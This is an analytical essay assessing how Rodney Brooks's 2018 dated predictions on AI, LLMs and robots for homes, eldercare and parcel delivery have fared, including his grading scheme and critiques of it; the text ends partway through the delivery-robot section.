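# Rodney Brooks's 2018 predictions about AI and robotics, and how they have fared

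## What Brooks predicted in 2018 and how he grades it

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 1 January 2018 he published predictions on his personal blog about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, and human spaceflight. The predictions had dates as late as 2050, and Brooks promised to review them every New Year's Day until then. He has kept the promise so far, publishing his eighth scorecard in January 2026.

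According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and was then founding director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007. He also started several companies, including iRobot, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI. iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes (Brooks, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). Rethink delivered thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories between 2012 and 2018 (Brooks, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 2026). Robust.AI makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories.

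Brooks has built and sold robots, and he still has a commercial interest in them. In his January 2026 scorecard, he cites a robot from his company, Robust.AI, as an example of one that copes with the physical world, and the company reprints the scorecard on its blog as *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*. He judges humanoid robots most harshly, and these presumably compete with his for customers and investors. That is a reason to check his grades against outside evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

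### How he chose the dates

Brooks called the 2018 post *My Dated Predictions* and admitted that some of the predictions might one day seem dated. He complained that people make wild claims about AI without consequence because nobody holds them to a specific year. His own predictions covered 32 years, until he would be 95 and expected to be too tired to argue about the results.

Brooks estimated when a technology would arrive by asking how much of it already existed. If nobody had shown it working even in a laboratory, he considered it very far off, even if physics allowed it. If it existed only as a prototype, he still considered it far off. If people already used versions of it at scale and the rest was gradual improvement, it might come fairly soon. An electric car, for example, keeps the brakes, seats, windscreen wipers and a century of manufacturing experience. A hyperloop, which would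 send passengers in sealed capsules through a tube hundreds of miles long, needs new life support, stations, rescue procedures and insurance, and nobody had demonstrated anything close. Brooks ruled out a commercial hyperloop before 2050.

Even a finished technology may then go unused. Brooks's example is IPv6, the internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996 because the older IPv4 was going to run out of addresses. In 2010 the target for the full switch was 2012. In 2014 IPv4 still carried 99% of traffic, and at the end of 2017 IPv6's share ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. No technical obstacle prevented the switch. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected IPv6 to be universal by about 2010. The example therefore counts against his method too, and suggests that his dates might be too early, even though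 they looked gloomy in 2018.

He spaced his dates by the same reasoning. For a robot that can get around a cluttered home, his earliest dates are 2026 for a lab demo, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. He allows only two years between lab demo and deployment for a conversational agent, because it could run on existing Google Home and Amazon Echo speakers.

Brooks later gave general figures for how long technologies take to develop and spread in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay of 1 August 2026. He says a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid lab demo. Software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. Hype moves much faster, and Brooks thinks people make outrageous predictions because they switch between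 these time scales. He heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, for example, and Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, still has a tiny fleet compared with the number of ordinary cars in San Francisco. Brooks chose these cases himself, and his January 2026 scorecard includes a counterexample. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, which Brooks says he did not foresee.

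### NET, BY and NIML

He writes his dates in three forms:

- **NET 2030** ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before 2030. Only an occurrence before 1 January 2030 makes the claim false.
- **BY 2030** means that the event will have happened by the end of 2030. The claim is false if the year closes without it.
- **NIML** ("not in my lifetime") means that the event will not happen before 2050. An occurrence before then makes it false, so it works like NET 2050.

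A NET prediction fails only if the event happens before the date given, and a BY prediction only if it hasn't happened by then. Brooks gave BY 2017, for example, for academic doubts about deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), and commented that this was already happening. He commits to a period only where he gives both a NET and a BY, as he does in two rows of the AI table.

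That table has 14 rows and 20 dated claims: 13 NETs, five BYs, one NIML, and one bare "2025". The Turing Test, in the sixth row, is a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Asimov's laws are rules for robots from science fiction.

| Prediction, in short | Brooks's dates | Still open after mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics voice doubts about deep learning | BY 2017 | |
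| Technical press reports its limits, and those of game-playing programs trained by reward | BY 2018 | |
| Popular press runs stories that the deep learning era is over | BY 2020 | |
| Venture investors see that "X + Deep Learning" is not enough | NET 2021 | |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI | NET 2023, BY 2027 | |
| Press and researchers outgrow the Turing Test and Asimov's laws as yardsticks | NET 2022 | |
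| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Both dates |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home, steps and clutter included | Lab demo NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | Both products |
| Robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | |
| Robot that takes a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025; deployed NET 2028 | |
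| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023; deployed 2025 | |
| AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Yes |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Yes |
| Robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of humans' as a six-year-old has | NIML | Yes |

The first six rows are about opinion, money and fashion. The other eight are about machines and contain 13 claims. Eleven of these (ten "no earlier than" dates and one "not in my lifetime") can fail only if a machine arrives early, so someone who answered "not soon" to all 11 would do as well as Brooks until one did. The other two claims predict dexterous hands by 2040, to which Brooks added "I hope!", and a deployed conversational agent in 2025. He didn't label the 2025 date as a deadline, but he later treated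 it as one and conceded that he had been too optimistic.

A NET ("no earlier than") date is a meaningful prediction when other people are predicting earlier years. Brooks can show that others did so for self-driving cars. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts, mostly by industry executives, as they stood in 2017. Of these, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his account none has come true. For AI he tends to cite single cases, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that deep learning, which he helped pioneer, would do better than radiologists within five years. It is therefore harder to tell how bold the NET dates in the AI table were when Brooks wrote them.

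Alongside the table, Brooks made a broader claim with no date. He wrote that no general intelligence able to do all sorts of things humans do would suddenly appear, and that for a long time progress would come as solutions to particular problems. He estimated that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical skill, but admitted that he had made up the percentage. He never grades the broader claim because the table has no row for it.

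### What a correct grade means

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) graded claims by colouring their dates green if the claim was accurate, red if he had been too pessimistic and blue if he had been too optimistic. He reserved a paler blue for a NET ("no earlier than") date that had gone green but whose event had still not happened years later. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) counted 14 greens, one red, one blue and one pale blue across his three tables.

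The pale blue grade went to his prediction of a dedicated freeway lane for driverless cars, which he had dated no earlier than 2021. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) called himself "technically correct", since no such lane had opened, and noted that nobody seemed to be working on one. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) changed the colour to "too optimistic". He had expected special lanes to be the sensible first step, but the companies had gone straight for cars that could drive anywhere. He wondered whether he deserved any credit for saying that something would not happen soon when nobody was trying to make it happen.

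A green NET, then, means only that the event did not come before the date. It may come decades later or never. In mid-2026 Brooks declared his NET 2028 for elder-care robots correct, but said the real date is much further away. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, were wildly optimistic, yet he still expects to mark them "not wrong". In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though overall he had been a little too optimistic. These judgments are compatible because the limits held while the events are running later than he expected.

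He sometimes forgets his own logic, though. In the mid-2026 post he said the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had shown such a robot in a lab. Both are NETs, and slow progress makes a NET more likely to hold. Brooks seems to have an expected year in mind when he writes a NET, and to worry about missing it, but he never wrote that year down. Since January 2025 his explanation of the colours has also left out pale blue, the only grade that marked this problem.

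### Changes to the rules

Brooks (2025) added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like an event he had put far in the future but are not, in his view, what everyone had promised. He mostly means systems that seem to work alone but get help from people the company doesn't mention.

Driverless taxis are the main example. Brooks had predicted that a taxi service in a major US city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would arrive no earlier than 2032 (NET 2032). By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. On a plain reading he had been too pessimistic, but he qualified that conclusion because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. The staff don't steer or brake, but they can tell a car to go around a truck that isn't going to move. His 2025 table prints NET 2032 twice in that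 row, apparently so that he could mark the prediction in two colours.

Whether this is fair depends on when he set the condition. The 2018 post defines a flying car in detail but does not say whether a car that gets remote help counts as driverless. In January 2019 Brooks added a comment that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". This arguably still allowed remote staff to advise a car, but by January 2021 he was ruling out any human in the loop, including remote overseers. He did not apply this rule consistently. After three rides in 2022 with Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company, he called the service "truly driverless". He reversed himself in January 2024, after Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. So he did tighten the wording after 2018, but he did most of it before any service was close to proving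 his predicted date wrong.

Brooks has since relaxed the condition for another prediction, that driverless taxis will not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning*, he counts services that use remote help. He still expects to be right, since Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to fifty during 2027.

In the same post, Brooks retired the long tables and said he will now bring up each remaining 2018 claim when its date arrives. He will still write about the three fields every January, along with five newer predictions for the decade to 2036, including ones on humanoid robots and large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT. He also graded seven claims early, all dated 2026 to 2028. Two of them are in the AI table, the NET 2028 claims for elder care and parcel delivery, where he sees no real progress. These early grades are themselves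 forecasts, because a NET 2028 claim can still prove wrong until the end of 2027. Across the three tables, 19 claims remain open, seven of them in AI, and none falls due before 2030.

One date in Brooks's tables has changed without any announcement, although he wrote in January 2025 and again in January 2026 that he had never altered their first three columns. The first driverless-taxi row, for a limited service in one major US city, was dated NET 2022 in the 2018 post and in the 2020 and 2021 scorecards, but has been dated NET 2021 since January 2022. The most likely explanation is a slip while he was recolouring the cell, since he graded the row that month. The new date is slightly easier to satisfy, but the change does not affect the grade, because Brooks holds that no such service existed before 2022. A reader who counts Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, which opened to the public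 in October 2020, would judge both dates wrong. All 20 dates in the AI table match the originals.

### Objections to the method

In a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a commenter called sashank_1509 complained that the bar for self-driving was so broad and ambiguous that probably nothing Waymo did could clear it. Brooks had cited reports of a remote intervention every mile or two. The commenter had heard that interventions were more than 100 miles apart, and suspected that Brooks would find a reason to dismiss even a figure of 1,000. Both figures are hearsay and prove little, but Brooks calls the intervention rate the key measure for self-driving cars and has not set a rate at which he would concede.

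He also gives no probabilities, so nobody can test his calibration, meaning whether the things he thinks 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. NET 2030 could mean he sees a 2% or a 40% chance of an earlier arrival, and both would get the same green grade. Even with percentages, 20 claims would be too few for that test. Telling a well-judged 70% from a badly judged 60% takes a great many questions, and the outcomes of several of these rows are linked, since better robot hands would help with both parcels and elder care.

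Brooks grades his own predictions, but he has marked some of them down. In January 2021 he judged that he had been too pessimistic about venture investors and called the prediction stupid. In January 2022, when he judged that the press was about to move beyond the Turing Test, he asked in brackets whether he was guilty of confirmation bias. He refused to accept Covid as an excuse for forecasts that failed in 2020, because underestimating the unexpected is the mistake he was warning about. The 2018 post is still online with its typos uncorrected, so anyone can check his grades against the original wording.

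This openness has won him admirers. *Worth Reading* (2021), a post on the ipSpace.net blog, called him the only forecaster its author knew of who wasn't afraid to compare old predictions with what happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented his sixth scorecard as a corrective to technology promoters' promises. Neither article does much to check his grades. The ipSpace author said the predictions were worth a post because they were gloomier than the daily hype.

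Another commenter in the Hacker News thread, qznc, suggested putting the predictions on a third-party platform such as Metaculus or Manifold, where forecasters attach probabilities to questions with written rules for how they will be settled. That would deal with most of the objections above for new predictions. It would help less with the old ones, because their wording would need so much extra definition that they would become different questions.

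Forecasting sites have so far paid the table little attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), a blog column on prediction markets, gave Brooks's self-grading one line and a link. The column also complained that the platforms ask such different questions that they are hard to compare, and suggested a standard yearly set. The closest questions on Metaculus only loosely match Brooks's rows. One of them, Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), concerns a robot that can change a baby's diaper unassisted, and 18 forecasters put it at July 2041. On another question, 53 forecasters expected a "reliable and general household robot" in August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. That falls between Brooks's NET 2030 for an expensive home robot and his NET 2035 for an affordable one, but his row requires only that the robot can navigate the house.

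## Predictions about hype, investors and the "next big thing"

Brooks has marked himself right on five of the first six rows of his AI table, and too pessimistic on the one about investors. The first two grades are easy to accept because those predictions were easy to satisfy. The other four are more doubtful, and his grade on investors may be too harsh.

### Doubts about deep learning

Brooks dated "academic rumblings about the limits of Deep Learning" BY 2017, a year that had ended the day before he published, so this was an observation, and it was accurate. In September 2017 Geoffrey Hinton had told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. That December Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, said at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Brooks's only forecast in this entry was that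 the pace would pick up, and in January 2019 he reported plenty of papers on the subject.

In the second row, Brooks predicted that by the end of 2018 the technical press would start reporting on the limits of deep learning, and of reinforcement learning in games, where a program learns by trial and error from its score. He linked to several such stories in January 2019. Andrey Kurenkov's *Reinforcement Learning's Foundational Flaw* (2018), in the online AI magazine The Gradient, is an independent example. Brooks made a similar criticism himself in January 2020. He wrote that a person who plays Go on the usual 19-by-19 board can switch to 18 by 18 without trouble, while a trained program has to start again from zero. Games also provide endless relevant data, but most real problems provide very little.

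The third row is harder to grade. Brooks predicted that by the end of 2020 the popular press would start running stories "that the era of Deep Learning is over". In January 2020 he thought the press wasn't quite there, though Axios and WIRED were getting close. A year later he decided that the prediction had come true, citing mainly an article in The Economist with the headline "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". But an article can say that people oversold a technology without saying that its era has ended. MIT Technology Review's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019) was better evidence, because it suggested that the era of deep learning might be coming to an end. That magazine is arguably technical rather than popular press, so the grade is defensible but generous.

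Brooks predicted only that such stories would appear, so he can be right even though the stories were wrong. Deep learning went on to produce nearly everything that people now call AI, and two of its most important results came out in 2020. Brooks expected that year not to stand out from the years around it, and he dismissed both results at the time. He called GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, one of the "overhyped stupidities" and wrote that its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a later version of the same model. He thought AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did not advance AI at all and might never transform drug discovery. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

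### What investors learned

In his fourth row, Brooks predicted that venture capitalists (VCs) would not realize before 2021 that an investment needs "something more than 'X + Deep Learning'" to pay off. He was mocking start-ups that promise to transform some trade, X, with neural networks. Brooks withdrew the prediction in January 2021, explaining that he had written it in frustration and that many VCs had since seen through the hype and were concentrating on fundamentals. He named no investors or deals.

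Brooks's own later comments conflict with this grade, which he has not changed. In January 2022 he complained about the "massive funding" that two start-ups, Wayve for cars and Waabi for trucks, had received the previous year. Both were trying to solve all of driving almost purely by learning, which is X + deep learning with driving as the X. By January 2025 he was writing that VC money always went to whatever promised impossibly large payoffs, and that VCs' faith in ever-larger models would hurt the pension funds that supply much of their capital.

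Venture funding figures support Brooks's later view. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted more than $100 billion of venture investment in AI companies in 2024, up from about $56 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was close to a third of all venture funding worldwide. Reuters reported in September 2024 that Safe Superintelligence, a company with about ten employees and no product, had raised $1 billion. These figures reflect investors' demand for AI but not their beliefs about it. Still, they make it hard to argue that venture capitalists had learned Brooks's lesson before 2021. If they hadn't, his original date was right and he conceded too soon.

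The row's lesson may also be wrong. Early investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have made enormous gains, at least on paper, from companies whose main product is a very large neural network. Brooks could fairly answer that these companies sell deep learning itself, and that his phrase was about the many firms applying it to something else, but the row has no test for telling the two apart. He admitted in 2018 that nobody would be able to say exactly when investors had changed their minds.

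### Are LLMs the "next big thing"?

The fifth row matters most because Brooks uses it to claim that he half foresaw large language models. He predicted the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" no earlier than 2023 and by the end of 2027. He wrote that someone was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. He also predicted that many people would claim the title for something before 2023, but that none of those claims would prove right.

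In January 2021, after three years of looking, Brooks saw no candidate for the next big thing. He thought it might come from work on abilities that machine learning lacked, such as common sense and attention, by which he meant knowing where to look. As an example of attention, he described his 18-month-old grandson, who ignored the wood of a locked door and fiddled with the lock.

In January 2022 Brooks considered three candidates for the "next big thing" and was not satisfied with any of them. The first was the transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs, which handles sequences such as sentences. The second was the foundation model, a large trained network that developers adapt to particular uses. The third was unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. All three seemed to him to be derivatives of deep learning. "If that is all we get I will be terribly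 disappointed", he wrote, adding that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. He accepted that something was going on with language models, but thought it was less important than people imagined.

In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT came out, Brooks instead named neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the older approach of programming explicit symbols and rules, as the likely next big thing. It had a new journal and supporters across the field, but he doubted it would last.

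In January 2024 Brooks declared his prediction correct, writing that by March 2023 it was clear that LLMs were the next big thing. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need* by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, had introduced the transformer in 2017, before he made his prediction. He admitted to some luck with the year, but otherwise credited a pattern. He had noticed that the ideas behind all of AI's big things existed for years before the excitement. Deep learning fits this pattern. By Brooks's account, researchers worked out backpropagation between about 1970 and 1982, but deep learning did not sweep through computer vision until around 2012.

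Critics object that LLMs are themselves deep learning, since they are many-layered neural networks trained by backpropagation, and so can't be the thing "beyond" it. Brooks has not answered this directly. His January 2024 argument rests on general agreement that LLMs were the big new thing, which is not in dispute. In January 2025 he described their design, and much of his description supports the objection. He wrote that each stack in the transformer is "a pure feed forward network", with many layers of simple units and no search or conventional algorithm.

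Brooks has some grounds for a reply. The same 2025 account describes two mechanisms added to the network: a loop that feeds each output word back in as input, and a random choice among the most likely next words, which makes the text vary. Two years earlier he had written that ChatGPT contained "a lot more mechanism" than a plain deep network, and that one might even class it as neuro-symbolic. He could also point out that his January 2022 list of past big things already included neural networks three times, so a fourth would not be strange. And in 2018 people mostly associated deep learning with programs that labelled images or played games. A system that writes essays and computer code on request was a real change, even if its parts were familiar.

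This reply is reasonable, but it conflicts with what Brooks had written earlier. In January 2022 he knew about transformers and language models, called them derivatives of deep learning, and wrote that they would earn him a bad grade. A year before that he had gone further, claiming that researchers had invented GPT-3's basic idea in 1956 and that it had only needed "more and bigger computers". A reader called this absurd, since nobody in 1956 knew how to train such a network. If GPT-3 was a 1956 idea on a bigger computer, it is hard to argue that its successors were a new thing dating from 2017.

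So the grade depends on what "beyond deep learning" means:

- **A different kind of technique.** LLMs don't count. NET 2023 is still correct, because nothing else arrived earlier either, but BY 2027 remains open and has about a year left. Brooks should not have claimed it.
- **Whatever replaced deep learning as the centre of attention.** LLMs count, and BY 2027 came true four years early. NET 2023 survives narrowly, since ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and most of the public excitement followed in 2023. But some researchers had got there sooner. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues described models such as GPT-3 as a paradigm shift. That was a claim to the title from before 2023, and it panned out, which Brooks had said would not happen.

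The first reading fits his wording better, and he read it that way himself until the evidence came in. He deserves some credit for expecting work that already existed to produce a major shift in the mid-2020s. He also admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs".

One of his newer forecasts makes the first reading look worse for him. Brooks (2025), in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, expects academics to explore replacements for the basic unit of today's neural networks. That unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a threshold, and squeezes the total into a fixed range:

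output = f(a₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Researchers had developed this model of a neuron by 1960. Early networks typically stacked the units in two or three layers, deep learning used about 12 in 2012, and LLMs use many more. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and storing its hundreds of billions of weights takes over a terabyte of memory, too much for a phone or a robot. Brooks argues that these demands create a huge incentive to replace the approach, but he predicts several candidates and no clear winner by 2036. If he is right, there will be no general agreement by 2027 on anything beyond deep learning in this deeper sense.

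This forecast is fairly safe. Laboratories have worked on alternatives to the standard unit for decades, so there will almost certainly be candidates, and there will be "no clear winner" unless something changes. The forecast would fail if a replacement took over within ten years, which is possible now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, but the historical record favors Brooks.

### The Turing Test and Asimov's laws

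Brooks gave 2022 as the earliest year in which the press and researchers would "generally mature beyond" the Turing Test and Asimov's three laws as measures of progress. He commented, "I wish, I really wish."

In January 2022 Brooks saw more articles questioning the test, and praised the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's analysis of how it applied to GPT-3. He expected that year to be the turning point. In January 2023 he reported that the test was missing from the "breathless press coverage" of ChatGPT. In January 2024 he found it largely missing again, cited a Nature story about its absence, and concluded that the change had happened.

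Brooks was at least partly wrong about the press. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then pick out the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. News outlets treated this as a milestone. Live Science, for example, reported that GPT-4.5 was the first model to pass an authentic Turing test. Jones more cautiously described the result as one piece of evidence among many about the kind of intelligence LLMs have.

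Brooks's prediction holds up better for researchers, who now compare models mainly on coding, mathematics and long practical tasks. But many of them never took the Turing test very seriously. Brooks quotes Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, who objected in 1956 that a machine could satisfy Turing's definition by looking up every reply in a big enough dictionary. Brooks's comments from 2023 and 2024 don't mention Asimov's laws, and it isn't clear that anyone ever measured progress by them.

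Brooks's date holds, because the press had plainly not outgrown the Turing Test before 2022. The 2025 coverage undermines his further statement that the press has outgrown it since.

### Later forecasts about language models

The 2018 table doesn't mention LLMs, so Brooks's later forecasts are a more direct test of his judgement about them. The first came in January 2023, in a list of predictions without dates. Brooks advised readers to calm down about ChatGPT, and wrote that LLMs "may find a niche", but that their novelty would wear off as people tried to build real systems with them and struggled to deliver on the hype.

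A reader commented under the post that Brooks was underrating ChatGPT. The reader had tried to stump it with everyday problems, such as getting a ring out of a storm drain with string and a sheaf of papers held by a paper clip, and was often surprised when it succeeded. Brooks later replied that he now felt he knew enough to write about such models, which suggests he had not looked at them very closely when he made the forecast.

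The forecast has failed. More than a billion people now use AI, and most of what they use is built around LLMs. Software developers rely on them heavily. Brooks has partly changed his view. In January 2026 he said coding assistants had made real progress and had a high impact, though he still called the field narrow. He was right that LLMs would keep making things up. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for calling functions that did not exist in Apple's operating system. These errors have wasted users' time and embarrassed lawyers who filed invented citations, but they have not confined LLMs to a niche.

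His second forecast was of an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse after a boom, as has happened more than once since the 1970s. In January 2020, Brooks was already worried about what would happen to research when the deep learning bubble burst. He closed his January 2024 scorecard by warning that another AI winter, and perhaps a winter for the whole technology industry, might be "just around the corner". The Los Angeles Times reprinted the warning four days later. Brooks also saw early signs that hype about LLMs had peaked.

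Nearly three years later, there has been no AI winter. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, double its revenue a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). In January 2026 Brooks wrote that AI and robotics were at "peak popular hype", two years after suggesting that the peak for LLMs might be over.

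Brooks could still be right about a crash. He doubts that the next decade's results will repay the investment, and others are worried too. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank considered AI financing increasingly circular and opaque. But Brooks wrote "may" and gave no year, and a crash in 2028 would be too late to count as "just around the corner". Anyone who had acted on the warning in January 2024 would have missed the largest expansion in the field's history. The missing date is odd, because in 2018 Brooks criticized people for making predictions without dates.

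The last forecast, from his 2025 set, runs to the start of 2036. Brooks expects LLMs that can explain which data led to which outputs to be the key to deployments that aren't annoying, dangerous or stupid. He also expects companies to surround LLMs with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and to compete mainly on those mechanisms.

In his first review, in January 2026, he offered three signs of this. Google's Gemini was giving citations with links, San Francisco buses carried a company's ads for AI guardrails, and coding assistants had improved quickly. The citations are weak evidence for the part about explanation. They generally point to pages the system looked up for its answer, and they don't trace the answer back to the model's training data. Coding assistants have spread even though they can't trace their output to training data either.

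The part about boxing in looks stronger. Coding assistants work inside conventional software that runs tests on their code and limits what they can access. Brooks takes their success as support for his view that more training doesn't necessarily make LLMs better and that boxing them in does. But their developers also trained the models intensively on programming tasks, so the example can't show whether the training or the boxing in mattered more. He will have trouble grading this prediction in 2036 unless he first decides what would count against it.

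## Predictions about robots for homes, care and delivery

Four rows of the AI table concern robots that get around homes, help the elderly, deliver parcels and use their hands. They contain eight predictions with dates, and Brooks has already judged four of them correct. Those grades are probably right, but robots have come closer to some of these milestones than his comments suggest.

### Getting around a home

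In 2018 Brooks made predictions about a robot that could get around "just about any US home", including its steps and clutter. His first date was for a lab demo, no earlier than (NET) 2026, so a convincing demo by the end of 2025 would have proved that date wrong.

In January 2022 Brooks praised Astro, Amazon's wheeled home robot, which could map an unfamiliar house within minutes but couldn't climb steps and mostly avoided clutter. Three years later he noted that former chief executives of iRobot and Cruise had raised money for home robots, and he thought a lab demo might be possible within a few years. In January 2026 he reported that no home robot had shown it could get around a cluttered house and deal with "even a single step".

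At the IFA electronics show in Berlin in September 2025, the vacuum makers Dreame and Eufy showed machines that carry a robot vacuum up and down stairs. The demonstrations took place on trade-show staircases, without the mess of a lived-in house.

Other robots had handled some clutter but not steps. In *OK-Robot* (2024), Peiqi Liu and colleagues sent a wheeled robot into ten homes to pick up objects and drop them elsewhere. It succeeded 58.5% of the time, and 82% in tidier rooms. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on two-armed wheeled robots, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in the training data. The company said the robots still made frequent mistakes.

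Four-legged robots come closest to combining the two abilities, but Brooks excludes the small ones, saying they flail their legs, are unsafe around children and can do nothing except scramble. The 2018 text requires only that the robot can navigate, so being useless for other purposes shouldn't matter. Larger four-legged robots can also do more than scramble. Boston Dynamics sells an arm for Spot that can open doors and pick things up. In a 2018 company film, Spot followed a route through an office and up a flight of stairs by itself, after an operator had driven it around once to build a map. Naoki Yokoyama and colleagues reported in 2023 that Spot had completed 59 of 60 fetching tasks in a furnished apartment and a university lab.

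Brooks could better defend his prediction by pointing to his original phrase, "just about any US home". No published test from before 2026 seems to show one robot handling both stairs and clutter in a range of unfamiliar homes. His date of NET (no earlier than) 2026 therefore holds, but it came closer to failing than he suggests.

Brooks's next date is 2030, for an expensive product, and companies are already selling humanoid robots for the home. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried one that autumn, a remote operator controlled everything she saw it do. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Brooks didn't specify in the 2018 row whether a robot with a remote operator would count, but his treatment of driverless taxis suggests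 he would object.

Dedezade (2026), in *By 2030, robots won't just clean your floors*, predicted in the gadget magazine Stuff that robots would "practically run your whole home" by 2030, though not as flawless butlers. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that the "homes" in humanoid companies' films are movie sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, complains more generally that a robot video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do, and that outsiders have few chances to try the robots themselves.

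### Physical help for the elderly

Brooks predicted that it would be 2028 at the earliest before a robot could physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He expected machines for single tasks to come first, and worried that elderly people's houses would soon be cluttered with robots.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that a few labs, especially in countries with aging populations, had demonstrated such single-task machines. About six months later he wrote that there was no solid demonstration, meaning one that "works again and again", of even one of these tasks. Both statements can be true if the lab demos were unreliable, but the second is much harsher, and he cites no new evidence for it.

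Reuters reported in February 2025 that AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, had rolled a man onto his side, a movement that carers use when changing diapers or preventing bedsores. It could also help a person sit up or put on socks. Brooks specified "lab demo" or "deployed" in the home and parcel rows, but in this one he wrote only of a robot that "can provide" physical help with more than one task. If a demonstration is enough to meet that wording, his prediction is already wrong.

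That reading overstates the robot's abilities, because a demonstration on a volunteer is much easier than helping a frail person out of a bath. Shigeki Sugano, who leads the project, expected care facilities to start using the robot around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen, then about $67,000. Even on that schedule, Brooks's prediction of no earlier than 2028 would hold.

Single-task machines are already on sale, so Brooks's mid-2026 remark looks too sweeping. The Japanese company Fuji sells Hug, a device that helps a person stand up and move from a bed to a wheelchair. A carer has to operate it, so Brooks might not call it a robot. The anthropologist James Wright watched staff try it in a Japanese nursing home, as he describes in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The staff stopped using it within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it suited only some residents.

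Brooks thinks the main obstacle is sensing and controlling force. A carer has to give way when someone leans on them and push back when someone starts to fall, and Brooks says no current robot can handle forces well enough to do that safely. He doesn't expect machine learning to fix this, because the robots' design and materials are part of the problem.

### The last ten yards of a delivery

Brooks's prediction about parcel delivery requires a robot to get the package inside the front door. He predicted a lab demo no earlier than 2025 and deployment no earlier than 2028. In January 2025 he forgot to grade the lab demo prediction. A year later he wrote that nobody had demonstrated anything like this, and that he no longer expected deployment this decade.

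Brooks describes one attempt, a 2019 film by Ford and Agility Robotics in which Agility's robot, Digit, climbs out of a van and carries a package to a front step. He dismisses the film as an early piece of "humanoid robot theater", because the sidewalk was wide, the only obstacle was an electric scooter and there were just three steps. Earlier that year, at the CES electronics show, the car-parts maker Continental had presented four-legged robots that carried parcels from a driverless van.

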